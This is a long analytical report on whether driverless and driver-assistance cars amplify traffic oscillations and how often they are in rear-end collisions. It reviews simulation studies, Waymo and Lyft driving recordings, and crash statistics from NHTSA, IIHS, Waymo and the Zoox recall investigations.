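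A narrower version of the claim holds. If the first follower handles a disturbance safely but an identical car further back, starting with the same gap, collides, the disturbance must have grown on the way. Amplification is therefore necessary for that kind of collision, though this is almost true by definition. Single-lane simulations cannot show how many rear-end collisions are of that kind, which is what matters.

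### Growth in risk and the cost of a collision

A platoon's collision risk can also grow or shrink from car to car, and *On the Local and String Stability Analysis of Traffic Collision Risk* (2024) tries to test for this directly. It defines risk as 1 divided by the time gap, so a car with a 1-second gap has twice the risk of a car with a 2-second gap. A platoon is stable in this sense if each car's departure from its steady risk is smaller than that of the car ahead.

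The researchers compared this test with ordinary string stability for 62.5 million combinations of a car's responses to gap, relative speed and its own speed. Every platoon that was stable in risk was also string stable, but some string-stable platoons were not stable in risk. The paper's concluding section mistakenly reverses this relationship. In one simulation with the Intelligent Driver Model, speed changes shrank along the platoon while changes in risk grew.

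The tests probably differ because the time gap does not vary in proportion to speed and distance when disturbances are large. When identical cars meet a very small disturbance, every quantity, including this measure of risk, changes by the same factor from one car to the next, so the tests should agree. The researchers' theory matched their simulations less well as disturbances grew, which limits its use for the hard braking that matters most. Their measure also ignores relative speed, and they did not count collisions.

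*On the Robotic Uncertainty of Fully Autonomous Traffic* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) models a lane used only by driverless cars. Collisions come from errors in sensing and control, and each car has a small, fixed chance of colliding at every time step. A collision blocks the lane, so its expected capacity is its normal capacity multiplied by the share of time it is clear. If shorter gaps raised the normal capacity from 2,000 to 2,200 cars an hour, expected capacity would rise only if the share of time the lane is clear fell by less than about 9 percent.

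Oscillation does not contribute to these collisions because the researchers assume that engineers can make every car string stable. One of the works they cite in support is by the group that found every ACC car it tested to be string unstable. If oscillations did grow along the lane, cars further back would be more likely to collide than cars at the front, and a single fixed probability could badly understate the risk in a long platoon.

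### What the simulations leave out

Most of these simulations have no separate emergency-braking system, although many cars on the road do. Adding one would prevent some of the simulated collisions, but a car that brakes at 0.9 times gravity forces the driver behind it to brake much harder. The simulations also leave out drivers who take over. Drivers in the Dutch motorway platoon braked when they thought their car would not, so simulations without them probably overestimate collisions for cars with driver assistance. They may represent driverless cars better, but none used the software of a real driverless car.

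Single-lane simulations leave out lane changes, which can prevent collisions or make them more likely. Swerving prevented 11 collisions in the Minneapolis recordings, but a simulated car in a single lane cannot swerve, and no other car can cut in front of it. Montanino and colleagues also used platoons of identical cars, whereas the cars in a real queue differ.

A simulation's time step can also affect its results. Treiber and colleagues found that updating the cars' motion every 2 seconds has about the same effect as a reaction time of 1 second, so a long step can produce instability that is not in the formula. Updating every 0.2 seconds or less removed the problem. A simulation can also miss brief contacts between updates. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* offers a method that limits the error both at and between updates.

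Few of the simulations cover the slow queues in which gaps are shortest. The lowest starting speed that Montanino and colleagues used was 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and the settings fitted to the American cars come from tests at even higher speeds. Applying those settings to a queue moving at 5 metres per second would take the formula well outside the conditions in which anyone has checked it.

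## Recordings of driverless cars and of the human drivers behind them

Most of what outsiders know about how driverless cars follow other vehicles comes from recordings that a few developers have published, mainly so researchers can train software to recognise other road users. A driverless car's sensors track traffic on all sides, so these recordings show how the car follows others and how people drive behind it.

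### An hour of Waymo following

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, released its first thousand clips of recorded driving in 2019, each 20 seconds long. In *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) searched the clips by hand for pairs of cars in which one followed the other, leaving out lane changes, large vehicles and cars responding to traffic lights or stop signs. A Waymo followed a human-driven car in 196 of the pairs, totaling about 65 minutes of driving. No clip contains more than one Waymo, so none shows a Waymo following another. Most of the driving was on city streets in dry daylight, and only 3.5 percent of the clips came from freeways.

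The Waymos kept longer gaps than human drivers at every speed, although the difference narrowed as speed rose. The curves that Hu and colleagues fitted give a median time headway of 3.5 seconds for the Waymos and 2.7 seconds for human drivers. Headway normally includes the length of the car ahead as well as the gap. The Waymos' headways varied about as much as human drivers' and did not cluster around any value, whereas ACC cars in test recordings cluster around their shortest and longest settings. A Waymo therefore does not seem to hold one chosen time gap.

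| | Waymo behind a human driver | Human driver behind a Waymo | Human driver behind another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 196 | 274 | 1,032 |
| Average gap at a standstill | 5.2 m | 2.2 m | 3.3 m |
| Average response time | 2.42 s | 1.84 s | 1.80 s |
| Readings with a TTC below 2 s | none | nearly 10% | in between |
| Lowest TTC in a steady stop at 1.5 m/s² | 2.6 s | 1.7 s | 2.1 s |

The Waymos also took longer to respond when the car ahead switched, for example, from accelerating to braking. Hu and colleagues think the delay is deliberate, because the software should be able to sense and decide about as quickly as a person. A gentle control rule would produce the same lag. At 10 metres per second, the typical Waymo's gap is about 3 seconds, roughly half a second longer than a 2.4-second response time. In Brill's model, a car whose time gap is longer than its response time can brake more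 gently than the car ahead. At their closest setting, the ACC cars tested at AstaZero had response times longer than their time gaps.

Judged by TTC, people look most dangerous when they follow a Waymo, but much of that may come from how close they stop to the car ahead. The last row of the table is calculated from the fact that when a driver brakes steadily to a halt behind a stationary car, TTC falls to a minimum of √(2 × final gap ÷ braking). With the standstill gaps that Hu and colleagues fitted, this minimum is below 2 seconds for people behind Waymos and above 2 seconds for the other two groups, even if all three brake equally hard.

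Their second measure, the braking needed to avoid a crash, supports this interpretation. Only 0.28 percent of the readings behind a Waymo exceeded their danger threshold of 3.35 metres per second squared. They left the factor of 2 out of the formula, so the real threshold was about half that. They suggest that people stop closer to a Waymo out of curiosity, but had no data on drivers' motives.

Hu and colleagues judged string stability by fitting the Intelligent Driver Model to each pair and applying the linear test. A smaller share of the Waymo fits than the human fits was string unstable, mainly because the Waymos kept longer gaps. Stability could not be observed directly because a 20-second clip is shorter than one cycle of the German test car's oscillation. The formula also omits response delay. Including it would make all these followers less stable, probably the slower-responding Waymos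 most of all.

### How unpredictable the driving is

Researchers can also compare human and automated drivers by how often each does something unexpected. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained neural networks to predict a car's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead from the previous 2.4 seconds. They divided each prediction error by the spread the network had predicted, then studied how often large errors occurred.

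Large errors were far more common than a bell curve allows, for both human drivers and automated cars. Chen and colleagues use a single number, the risk index, to describe how slowly errors become rarer as they get larger. It averaged 0.210 for human drivers and 0.209 for automated cars. With an index of 0.21, about one reading in 27 has an error more than five times the expected spread, compared with one in 1.7 million for a bell curve. Part of this difference arises because the networks underestimated the ordinary spread as well as the extremes. The fitted curve has a standard deviation of about 2.2, where it should have 1.

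The near-identical averages are weak evidence about driverless cars in particular, because seven of the nine automated datasets come from ACC cars. The other two come from Waymo and from Argo AI, a former developer of self-driving software. The index also describes the shape of the errors and not their size, so a car that barely varies its speed can score the same as one that lurches. A regular oscillation would hardly affect the index, because a car that speeds up and slows down every 27 seconds is easy to predict 0.2 seconds ahead.

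### From four-second segments to a line of 100 vehicles

Lyu and colleagues used far more data than Hu and colleagues and directly studied what happens along a line of cars. They cut recordings of human and automated following into more than 10 million overlapping four-second segments and fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to each. A second network then learned how the model's settings vary with traffic conditions and with the pairing of human and automated cars, so it could generate plausible settings for any follower in an imaginary line.

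They built lines of 100 vehicles with different shares of automated cars, some scattered and some clustered together, and drew 100 random lines for each mix. They calculated each follower's amplification gain from the linear formula. Multiplying the gains along the line gives the factor by which a disturbance would grow or shrink between the first vehicle and the last.

| | 10 m/s | 20 m/s | 30 m/s |
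|---|---|---|---|
| Followers that amplify at least some oscillations | 57–67% | 27–53% | 14–24% |
| Growth from first to last vehicle (95th percentile, worst mixes) | about 3.5 times | about 1.4 times | under 1.05 times |
| The same growth per follower | 1.3% | 0.3% | under 0.05% |
| Shortest period that typically grows | about 1 minute | over 9 minutes | about 26 minutes |

The growth figures are for the worst 5 percent of lines in the mixes that amplified most, so growth was smaller in a typical line. Those mixes had many automated cars clustered together, where each slightly amplifying car adds to the growth from the one ahead. At 20 and 30 metres per second, automated followers were more likely to amplify than human ones. At 10 metres per second, the speed closest to a queue, growth was strong with either kind of follower, even though the automated cars kept longer gaps than people did.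 Lyu and colleagues conclude that making the gaps longer still would cut the road's capacity without necessarily stopping the growth, and they prefer to change how the cars respond to their leader's speed.

Even if speed swings grew 3.5 times from the first car to the last, these cars would not come near a collision. If the first car's speed swings by 0.5 metres per second either side of 10, once a minute, the last car's speed swings by about 1.75 metres per second, and its gap by roughly 4 metres either side of an average of more than 20. Its acceleration never exceeds about 0.2 metres per second squared. Lyu and colleagues did not look for collisions.

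They checked the calculation with simulations of the full formula, in which the leader's speed varied by 5 percent. At 10 metres per second, the oscillation grew from the first vehicle to the last in all three example lines. At 20 and 30, it shrank in all the examples, and at 20 it shrank least in the line with the most automated cars. When they put the vehicles on a ring slightly too crowded for smooth flow, slow patches formed and moved backwards at 2 to 3 metres per second. The patches were better organised where there were more automated cars, but each picture came from a single run, and the density changed along with the mix of vehicles.

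The largest weakness is that the segments last only four seconds. The disturbances that grow take a minute or more, so the result depends on assuming that a formula fitted to four seconds of driving also describes the car's response over a minute. Lyu and colleagues say that detecting such slow disturbances requires long recordings and long platoons.

The results are also hard to reconcile with the track tests. At 1.3 percent per car, a 6 mph slowdown would grow to about 6.6 mph after seven followers. Behind the seven American sedans it grew to 25 mph, and they were travelling at 50 mph, where the calculated growth is even weaker. The missing response delay probably accounts for some of the difference. The sedans were also following at their closest setting, while the recordings cover many settings and cars. The calculation probably understates the instability of production ACC, at least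 when drivers choose short gaps.

Zhou and colleagues compiled ULTra-AV, the main source of the automated recordings, from 13 datasets, and they label only the two from Waymo as driverless. They class Argo AI's cars as driver assistance, although those cars carried the company's self-driving technology. The Waymo cars drove on city streets, while most of the others drove on highways or test tracks, so the results at 10 metres per second probably reflect driverless cars more than the results at 30 metres per second do.

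Each Waymo clip contains only one Waymo, so pairs in which one automated car follows another must come mostly from ACC platoons. The finding that clustered automated cars amplify disturbances most therefore comes largely from ACC data. This may explain the disagreement with Hu and colleagues, who found the Waymos more stable than human drivers.

### Smoother driving behind an automated car

An automated car also affects traffic through the person driving behind it. In *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior*, Lu, Tan and Zhang (2023) started with the pairs that Hu and colleagues had extracted and kept those with ordinary-sized cars, headways below 5 seconds and average speeds above 3 metres per second. This left 108 clips of people following a Waymo and 291 of people following another human driver.

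People drove more smoothly behind the Waymos. Their speed typically changed by 0.44 percent from one tenth of a second to the next, compared with 0.54 percent behind a human driver. They braked less sharply for the same loss of safety margin and used an estimated 7 percent or so less fuel, based on a standard formula. Average headway and safety margin did not differ significantly.

The difference came from how the leader drove. Waymos varied their speed less than human leaders did, and the variation in a follower's speed was strongly correlated with its leader's (0.79). Lu and colleagues then matched 50 clips of each kind in which the leaders had nearly identical speed records. The difference in followers' speed variation shrank from 0.10 to 0.02 percentage points and the fuel saving from 7 to 1 percent, and neither remained statistically significant. The smaller sample would not normally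 shrink a real difference this much, though it could make one insignificant. So people seem to drive steadily when the car ahead does, whether a person or a computer is driving that car.

The study does not show that a Waymo damps traffic waves. Showing that would require comparing the Waymo's speed with the speed of the car ahead, then following the disturbance to the car behind. The Waymos may have varied their speed less because the cars ahead of them drove more steadily or the streets were emptier.

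In earlier field experiments, people followed an automated car on a closed course or a planned route. According to Lu and colleagues, Mahdinia and colleagues (2021) programmed the lead car with an ACC-type rule and ran it through five speed patterns. The people behind it drove more smoothly and safely, and used less fuel, than when they followed a human driver. Zhao and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of the car's driving from the effect of its appearance. Followers drove as usual when they could not tell that the lead car was automated, but when they could tell, the change in their driving depended on how much they trusted the technology. An open-road recording of a Waymo mixes the two effects because the car's sensors make it easy to recognise.

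### Closer approaches in the Lyft recordings

Sun, Huang and He (2024) used a much larger sample in *Characterizing Heterogeneous Car-Following Behaviors of Human Drivers in Mixed Traffic*. It came from 20 automated test cars that the ride-hailing company Lyft ran on fixed routes in Palo Alto, California, between October 2019 and March 2020. The sample included 19,754 events in which a person followed one of these cars and 22,840 in which a person followed another human driver. The events lasted about 21 seconds on average. A clustering program sorted the events into four driving styles by speed, headway and how hard the follower braked and accelerated.

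In all four driving styles, followers came closer to a collision at their worst moment when they were behind a Lyft car. Sun and colleagues measured this as 1 divided by time to collision (TTC), which rises with danger. The increase ranged from 0.018 to 0.042 per second and was largest among people who followed closely at low speed. The largest increase would cut a lowest TTC of 10 seconds to about 7, which is still not an emergency.

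People drove more smoothly behind the Lyft cars only in the two low-speed styles. In the most common style, which covered about 60 percent of events, people drove fast and responded only slightly to the car ahead, and their speed varied slightly more behind a Lyft car. Sun and colleagues suspect that people find the automated cars' speed harder to predict and so react later and more abruptly.

Sun and colleagues could not test that idea because they did not match the leaders. The driving styles do not correct for this, since two of the six measures that define them describe the leader's speed. If the Lyft cars slowed for junctions more often than the human leaders did, people would close in on them more often without driving any differently. Sun and colleagues recommend that a future study match the leaders' speed records, which removed most of the difference in the Waymo data.

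The fits by Lyu and colleagues agree with the Lyft events and have the same weakness. People behind automated cars had an average fitted time gap of 1.0 seconds, compared with 1.35 seconds behind human-driven cars, and a standstill gap of 0.4 metres instead of 2.4. But the pairs of human drivers included motorway traffic, and Lyu and colleagues warn that the fitted values reflect the road as well as the driver.

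Much of the remaining disagreement between these studies comes from what they measured. Lu and colleagues averaged headway over a whole clip and set TTC aside as unreliable for short recordings, while Sun and colleagues took the single worst TTC in each event. A driver who usually keeps a good distance but occasionally closes in quickly would look normal in the first study and worse in the second. Lu and colleagues also dropped the slowest clips, in which people creep up to a stopped Waymo and TTC is lowest, whereas the Lyft study kept any event in which the follower was moving at 1 metre per second or more.

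### When braking does not match

A driving simulator lets researchers control how the lead car drives. In *Preventing Crashes in Mixed Traffic with Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Sharma, Talebpour and colleagues (2020) had 48 people aged 18 to 30 follow a car along a straight road with eight stop signs. Half of them followed a scripted "automated" leader, which pulled away gently and braked at a constant 1, 2.25, 2.75 or 3.25 metres per second squared. The other half followed a leader that copied the recorded speeds of four experienced drivers. Nobody told the participants what the experiment was for.

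Across all stops, participants' braking differed significantly from the scripted leader's (p = 0.04) but not from the human-modelled leader's (p = 0.85). Behind the scripted car, they tended to brake late, slow to about 5 mph and then creep up to the stop sign. The evidence of a mismatch is weak, because none of the four braking rates showed a significant difference when tested separately, and the leader's and follower's average braking was almost the same at each rate.

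People behind the scripted car also kept an average clearance of 25 metres, compared with 46 metres behind the human-modelled one. The difference probably has more to do with the script than with automation. The scripted car accelerated slowly and never exceeded 30 mph, so its followers could easily keep up, while the recorded human drivers went faster and their followers fell behind. The smallest recorded clearance was below zero in both groups, which may mean that at least one person in each drove into the leader, although the researchers do not discuss this.

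The experiment's script followed one idea of how an automated car brakes and did not come from any company's software. Its result agrees with the matched Waymo clips in one respect, since people reacted to the lead car's motion without knowing who was driving.

A following driver is in the most danger when the car ahead stops without warning. *Analyzing Rear-End Collision Risk Relevant to Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) models an automated car that stops in its lane while a human driver follows. The simulated human brakes in response to what they see and sometimes looks away from the road. The model samples the length of each glance away jointly with the driver's time headway, so it can account for any tendency to look away longer when the car ahead is farther off.

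Brill's arithmetic, described with the simulations, shows how a short gap and a glance away from the road can combine to cause a collision. Suppose an automated car and the car behind it are both travelling at 10 metres per second, with a time gap of 1.5 seconds. The automated car brakes to a stop at 3 metres per second squared, and the driver behind can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. That driver has about 2.5 seconds to start braking. A driver who looks down for two seconds just as the brake lights come on, and then takes another second to react, hits the car. With a 3-second gap, the same driver would have a second to spare. The automated car does not oscillate in this example, and a human driver who stopped in the same way would be in the same danger. The model cannot show whether automated cars stop like this more often than people do.

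### Intentions and crashes

Recordings show what a car did but not why. A driverless car that drops back from its leader may be overreacting, or it may be leaving room for a cyclist whom the analyst has filtered out of the data. Hu and colleagues watched animations of their clips to remove such cases, but nobody can do that for 10 million segments.

The raw Waymo positions, speeds and accelerations were also inconsistent with one another, so Hu and colleagues removed outliers and smoothed the rest, which may have erased any small, rapid throttle and brake corrections. The Lyft recordings ended in March 2020 and the first Waymo clips are from 2019 or before. The software has changed since then, so the driving they show may differ from that of cars on the road in 2026.

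Crashes are the hardest events to capture in this kind of data. At an assumed 10 metres per second, the 65 minutes of Waymo following cover about 24 miles. Chen and colleagues cite real-world rates of 0.6 to 1 crash per million miles for automated cars, so a researcher would need tens of thousands of times as much driving to expect a single crash. Extreme-value analysis can estimate crash risk without recorded crashes by fitting a curve to the worst near misses and extending it to the point of contact. But the method needs near misses, and the Waymos in Hu and colleagues' clips never had a TTC below 2 seconds.

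Chen and colleagues used simulation to estimate crash rates from the variation in ordinary driving. Each simulated car repeatedly drew its acceleration at random from the fitted distribution while interacting with up to eight others. With a bell curve, simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, where about 70 would be realistic. With the heavier-tailed curve, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with a real rate of about 2. Cars modelled on the Waymo data had 1.3 per million miles, compared with a real rate of 0.6 to 1.

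The researchers report that neither figure differs significantly from the real one. Their test statistics imply that the heavier-tailed results rest on only about four simulated crashes for human drivers and eight for automated cars, so the test could hardly have detected a difference. About 80 percent of the simulated human crashes were rear-end collisions, a share presumably based on a similarly small number of crashes. The simulation also does not distinguish crashes that began with one car's random lapse from those in which a disturbance had grown along the line.

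## What crash records show about rear-end collisions

Companies that run automated cars on public roads in the United States must report their collisions to regulators. These reports now cover hundreds of millions of miles, while the published recordings of driverless cars following other vehicles cover only hours. A crash report usually shows which vehicle hit the other but seldom how the two were moving in the minute before, so the reports are much better evidence of how often collisions happen than of oscillation.

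### Mostly hit from behind

Since 2014, California has required companies testing automated cars to report every collision that causes injury or damage. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) analysed the first 26 reports, from September 2014 to March 2017. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, filed 22 of them. All the cars carried a trained driver. The paper classed 62 percent of the crashes as rear-end collisions, usually with a human driver hitting the test car from behind. The only test car that hit the vehicle ahead, on Highway 101, was being driven manually. Most of the test cars were stopped or nearly stopped, and in 60 percent of cases the two vehicles' speeds differed by less than 10 mph.

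Rear-end collisions made up 62 percent of the automated-car crashes, about twice their share in ordinary traffic. Favarò and colleagues warned against concluding that automated cars were twice as likely to be in a rear-end collision. They thought the software was preventing most other kinds of crash, so rear-end collisions made up more of those that remained.

They also calculated that the test cars had a crash every 42,000 miles, compared with every 500,000 miles for conventional cars. This comparison is unfair to the test cars because the conventional figure covers only crashes that police recorded, while the California reports include even the slightest scrapes. The conventional figure also counts each crash once, but the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so a conventional car is in a police-reported crash about every 280,000 miles. In another 2017 study, Teoh and Kidd counted only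 the Google crashes serious enough for a police report and found a rate 64 percent lower than that of human drivers.

NHTSA has required reports of automated-vehicle crashes nationwide since 2021. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) covers those filed up to June 2025, which include 1,437 crashes of cars and other light vehicles. About 31 percent were rear-end collisions, half the share in the early California reports. The automated car was still the one hit in 97 percent of these rear-end collisions. Cars with no safety driver were hit from behind 256 times and hit the vehicle ahead 6 times.

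Rear-end collisions made up 57 percent of crashes when the software was driving with a safety driver on board, close to the early figure, but only 25 percent when there was no safety driver. The driverless cars had many more crashes of other kinds. Vehicles travelling the same way sideswiped them or hit them at an angle 234 times, and other vehicles backed into them 163 times. The smaller share of rear-end collisions therefore doesn't mean that other drivers had stopped running into automated cars. These counts aren't adjusted for mileage, so they can't show crash rates.

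Wiacek also recorded what the automated car was doing when the vehicle behind hit it. Of the cars with no safety driver, 78 percent had stopped, 13 percent were moving at a steady lower speed and 9 percent, or about 23 cars in four years, were slowing down. The number of crashes that followed braking is probably higher, since a car that had braked to a halt a second earlier would count as stopped.

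### Striking and being struck, per mile

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tried to count only the crashes that human drivers would also have reported. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, merged duplicates, and removed incidents that happened off public roads, were not crashes, or occurred while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 (22 percent).

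Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of the 159 crashes. Waymo publishes its mileage, about 50 million driverless miles in this period, so the researchers could compare its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. The expected numbers below are how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| | Waymo | Expected | Difference | 95% interval |
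|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 64 | 203 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Hit the car ahead (two-vehicle crashes) | 2 | 22 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Hit from behind (two-vehicle crashes) | 13 | 22 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |

Crashes in which a driverless car hits the car ahead are the most direct evidence about its own oscillation, because a car whose gap swings too widely becomes the striking vehicle. Driverless cars had two such reportable two-vehicle crashes in 50 million miles, so collisions caused by their own oscillation must be rare on city streets, if they happen at all.

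The evidence on being hit from behind is weaker. The 40 percent reduction is based on 13 crashes, and its uncertainty interval includes zero difference from human drivers. Another four front-to-rear crashes must have involved three or more vehicles, compared with about 20 expected at the human rate. A disturbance that grew along a line of cars could cause such a pile-up, but four crashes are too few to conclude much.

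The researchers' screening also removes most of the minor collisions that oscillation would be most likely to cause in a slow queue. Across all the companies, they judged 209 of 262 front-to-rear crashes too minor for a police report. They cautiously counted every "maybe" as reportable, and police were involved in only 16 percent of the incidents they excluded. The screening makes the comparison with human drivers fairer, but it could hide an increase in bumps at 3 mph.

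The study compares Waymos with human drivers that include drunk, tired and distracted ones, and an alert, careful driver would be harder to beat. The areas don't match exactly either, because Waymo's San Francisco service kept roughly to San Francisco County, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding places.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a comparison that covers more than five times as many miles, 271.3 million through June 2026, and counts crashes in which anyone reported an injury. Its cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes of this kind, 48 percent fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers. They were in 34 front-to-rear crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, compared with 57 expected. Both reductions are statistically significant. At 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon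 and colleagues, 2025) reported significant reductions in injury crashes for six types of crash, but not for front-to-rear crashes.

The expected numbers come from police-reported crashes in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most and raises the injury figures because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. As a result, its human injury rate is 3.77 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.49 for Teoh and colleagues. But Waymo also counts more injuries in its own crashes, 0.67 per million miles compared with 0.28, partly because the IIHS researchers usually exclude cases where someone complained of pain and then left the scene. The overall reductions are almost identical, at 82 and 81 percent.

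The two sources agree less well on front-to-rear crashes, where Teoh and colleagues found a 70 percent reduction and Waymo found 48 percent. Neck pain after a light bump is a typical rear-end injury, so leaving out such complaints probably removes more rear-end crashes than crashes of other types.

Waymo's published totals do not separate the crashes in which its car hit the vehicle ahead from those in which it was hit from behind, so the split has to be estimated. Every two-vehicle rear-end collision has one striking and one struck vehicle, so Waymos would be expected to be struck in about half of the 169 expected crashes, or 85. In the IIHS study, the Waymo was struck in 13 of 15 two-vehicle cases, and in Wiacek's data, the car without a safety driver was struck in 256 of 262. If Waymo's 88 injury crashes split similarly, other drivers would have hit Waymos from behind in 76 to 86 of them,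 compared with the expected 85. The same split of the airbag crashes gives 29 to 33, compared with 28 or 29 expected.

By this estimate, human drivers run into Waymos about as often as they run into each other, at least in crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag. Almost all of Waymo's advantage in rear-end collisions then comes from seldom hitting the car ahead. The estimate depends heavily on the correction for unreported injuries. Without it, the 85 would fall to about 57, and Waymos would seem to be hit from behind considerably more often than human drivers. Some correction is needed because many people do not report minor injuries, but the right size for rear-end crashes is unknown. It may be larger than 32 percent, since injuries in these crashes are often minor.

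Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a review of 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many of them involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Even when a following driver made a mistake, though, the car ahead may also have stopped awkwardly, and Waymo is unlikely to emphasise that in its own reports.

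### A high share with a low rate

Rear-end collisions make up a large share of Waymo's crashes, even though Waymos have fewer of them per mile than human drivers. The table groups the injury crashes by type, following Waymo's list, which leaves out a few crashes included in its overall rates.

| Injury crashes | Expected | Waymo | Reduction | Share of expected | Share of Waymo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
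| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 17% | 53% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 41% | 9% |
| All other types | 416 | 64 | 85% | 42% | 38% |
| Total | 989 | 167 | 83% | 100% | 100% |

The front-to-rear share tripled because the other types of crash fell much further. If Waymos had been in as many intersection crashes as human drivers (404 instead of 15), the same 88 front-to-rear crashes would make up 16 percent of their total, slightly below the human share.

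A low share of rear-end crashes can be misleading because it may reflect more crashes of other types. In the IIHS data, 17 percent of crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former driverless-taxi company, were front-to-rear, compared with 30 percent for Waymo. Part of the reason is that 29 percent of Cruise's crashes were T-bone collisions, in which the front of one vehicle hits the side of another. The study has no crash rates for Cruise because it lacked comparable mileage figures.

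Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, stressed Waymo's high share of rear-end crashes in a February 2026 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports the group's findings that about 80 percent of Waymo's crashes were rear-end impacts, compared with about 30 percent for human drivers nationally, and that 45 percent of Waymo's crashes involved no passengers. Cathy Chase, the group's president, argued that empty cars lower the injury rate regardless of how well they drive. Shaun Kildare, its research director, added that Waymo's mileage is still very small compared with the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive each year.

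The 80 percent is far above the 31 percent in Wiacek's analysis, the 30 percent in the IIHS study and the 53 percent among Waymo's injury crashes. The group may have counted every crash that damaged the back of a Waymo, including those in which another vehicle backed into it. Even if the figure is right, it is a share of crashes, so it cannot show that Waymos are hit more often per mile. The rate at which Waymos are hit from behind would support the group's concern, because it may be no lower than the rate for human drivers.

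The objection about empty cars is stronger. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos had nobody inside, and 81 percent of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent when someone was on board. Empty cars matter especially in rear-end collisions, where people in the struck car can suffer whiplash. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, inside or outside its cars, and that empty cars cannot explain a reduction of more than 80 percent. That reply is convincing for injury crashes as a whole but less so for front-to-rear crashes, where the reduction is only 48 percent. However, front-to-rear crashes with airbag deployments fell by a similar 41 percent, which suggests that empty cars explain the reduction only partly at most, because airbags deploy whether or not a Waymo has passengers.

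Kildare's objection applies mainly to rare outcomes such as deaths. The precision of a crash rate depends on the number of crashes, and Waymo's 88 are enough to show a reduction of about half, provided the human benchmark is sound.

### Crashes after sudden braking

Some collisions with automated cars did begin with a brake that the software should not have applied. The clearest cases involve Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024) describes two crashes in which motorcyclists ran into the back of Toyota Highlanders that Zoox had equipped for testing. Both riders had minor injuries. Zoox (2025) later gave the agency an account of each:

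- On 24 April 2024 in Las Vegas, a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake, when the Zoox car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it.
- On 28 April in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind the Zoox car. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard.

A safety driver was on board in both Zoox crashes. Zoox introduced a temporary fix the day after each crash and finished updating its software in November 2024. It told NHTSA that neither problem was a safety defect, because it considered such situations unlikely and their consequences mild, but it filed a recall covering 258 vehicles in March 2025. NHTSA (2025) described the fault as unexpected hard braking, for example when a motorcyclist approaches fast from behind or a cyclist enters a nearby crosswalk.

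In addition to using crash reports, NHTSA's investigators asked Zoox for instances of hard braking by its software, which the company identified by deceleration and other thresholds. In NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), they concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a motorcyclist, cyclist or pedestrian, and three caused injuries. A count based on federally required crash reports would have missed one of the four, because the rules did not require a report of it. Zoox told the agency that neither of the two problems had recurred after 28 April 2024 and that its cars without a safety driver had never had them.

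In February 2022, NHTSA also opened an investigation of about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, after 354 complaints in nine months that cars had braked for no reason while driver assistance was on. Some owners said this happened repeatedly on one drive. When it opened the investigation, the agency knew of no crashes or injuries from the braking. The complaints show that a problem exists, but they don't show how often it occurs, because they come only from owners who chose to write in.

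Hard braking can also injure people without a collision. In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch published a review of workplace-injury records for Waymo and Zoox test drivers. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. Transdev, which employs drivers for Waymo, reported 11 of them in 2025 (Mogg, 2026, *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*). One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for an unexplained reason. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for debris that wasn't there.

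Waymo pointed to the tens of millions of miles it has driven with human operators, and Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few for the distance covered. Neck injuries to human drivers from their own hard braking are rarely recorded, so nobody can say whether the injury rate is high. But the injuries make it plausible that drivers behind these cars sometimes face a stop they had no reason to expect.

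According to a study reported by Land Line, a trucking magazine, self-driving companies are quick to blame human drivers for following inattentively when those drivers were caught off guard by a car that slowed for no reason. The engineer Missy Cummings told the magazine that the danger is much greater with driverless trucks, because a truck that brakes suddenly at high speed can jackknife. Crash rates offer little support for the idea that Waymos are often hit this way, since human drivers seem to hit them from behind no more often than they hit each other. No comparable rate exists for Zoox or for driverless trucks.

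The Las Vegas and San Francisco crashes each followed a single hard brake, so they are not evidence of car-following instability. The search for hard braking in Zoox's logs would have missed a car that oscillated as gently as the German test car.

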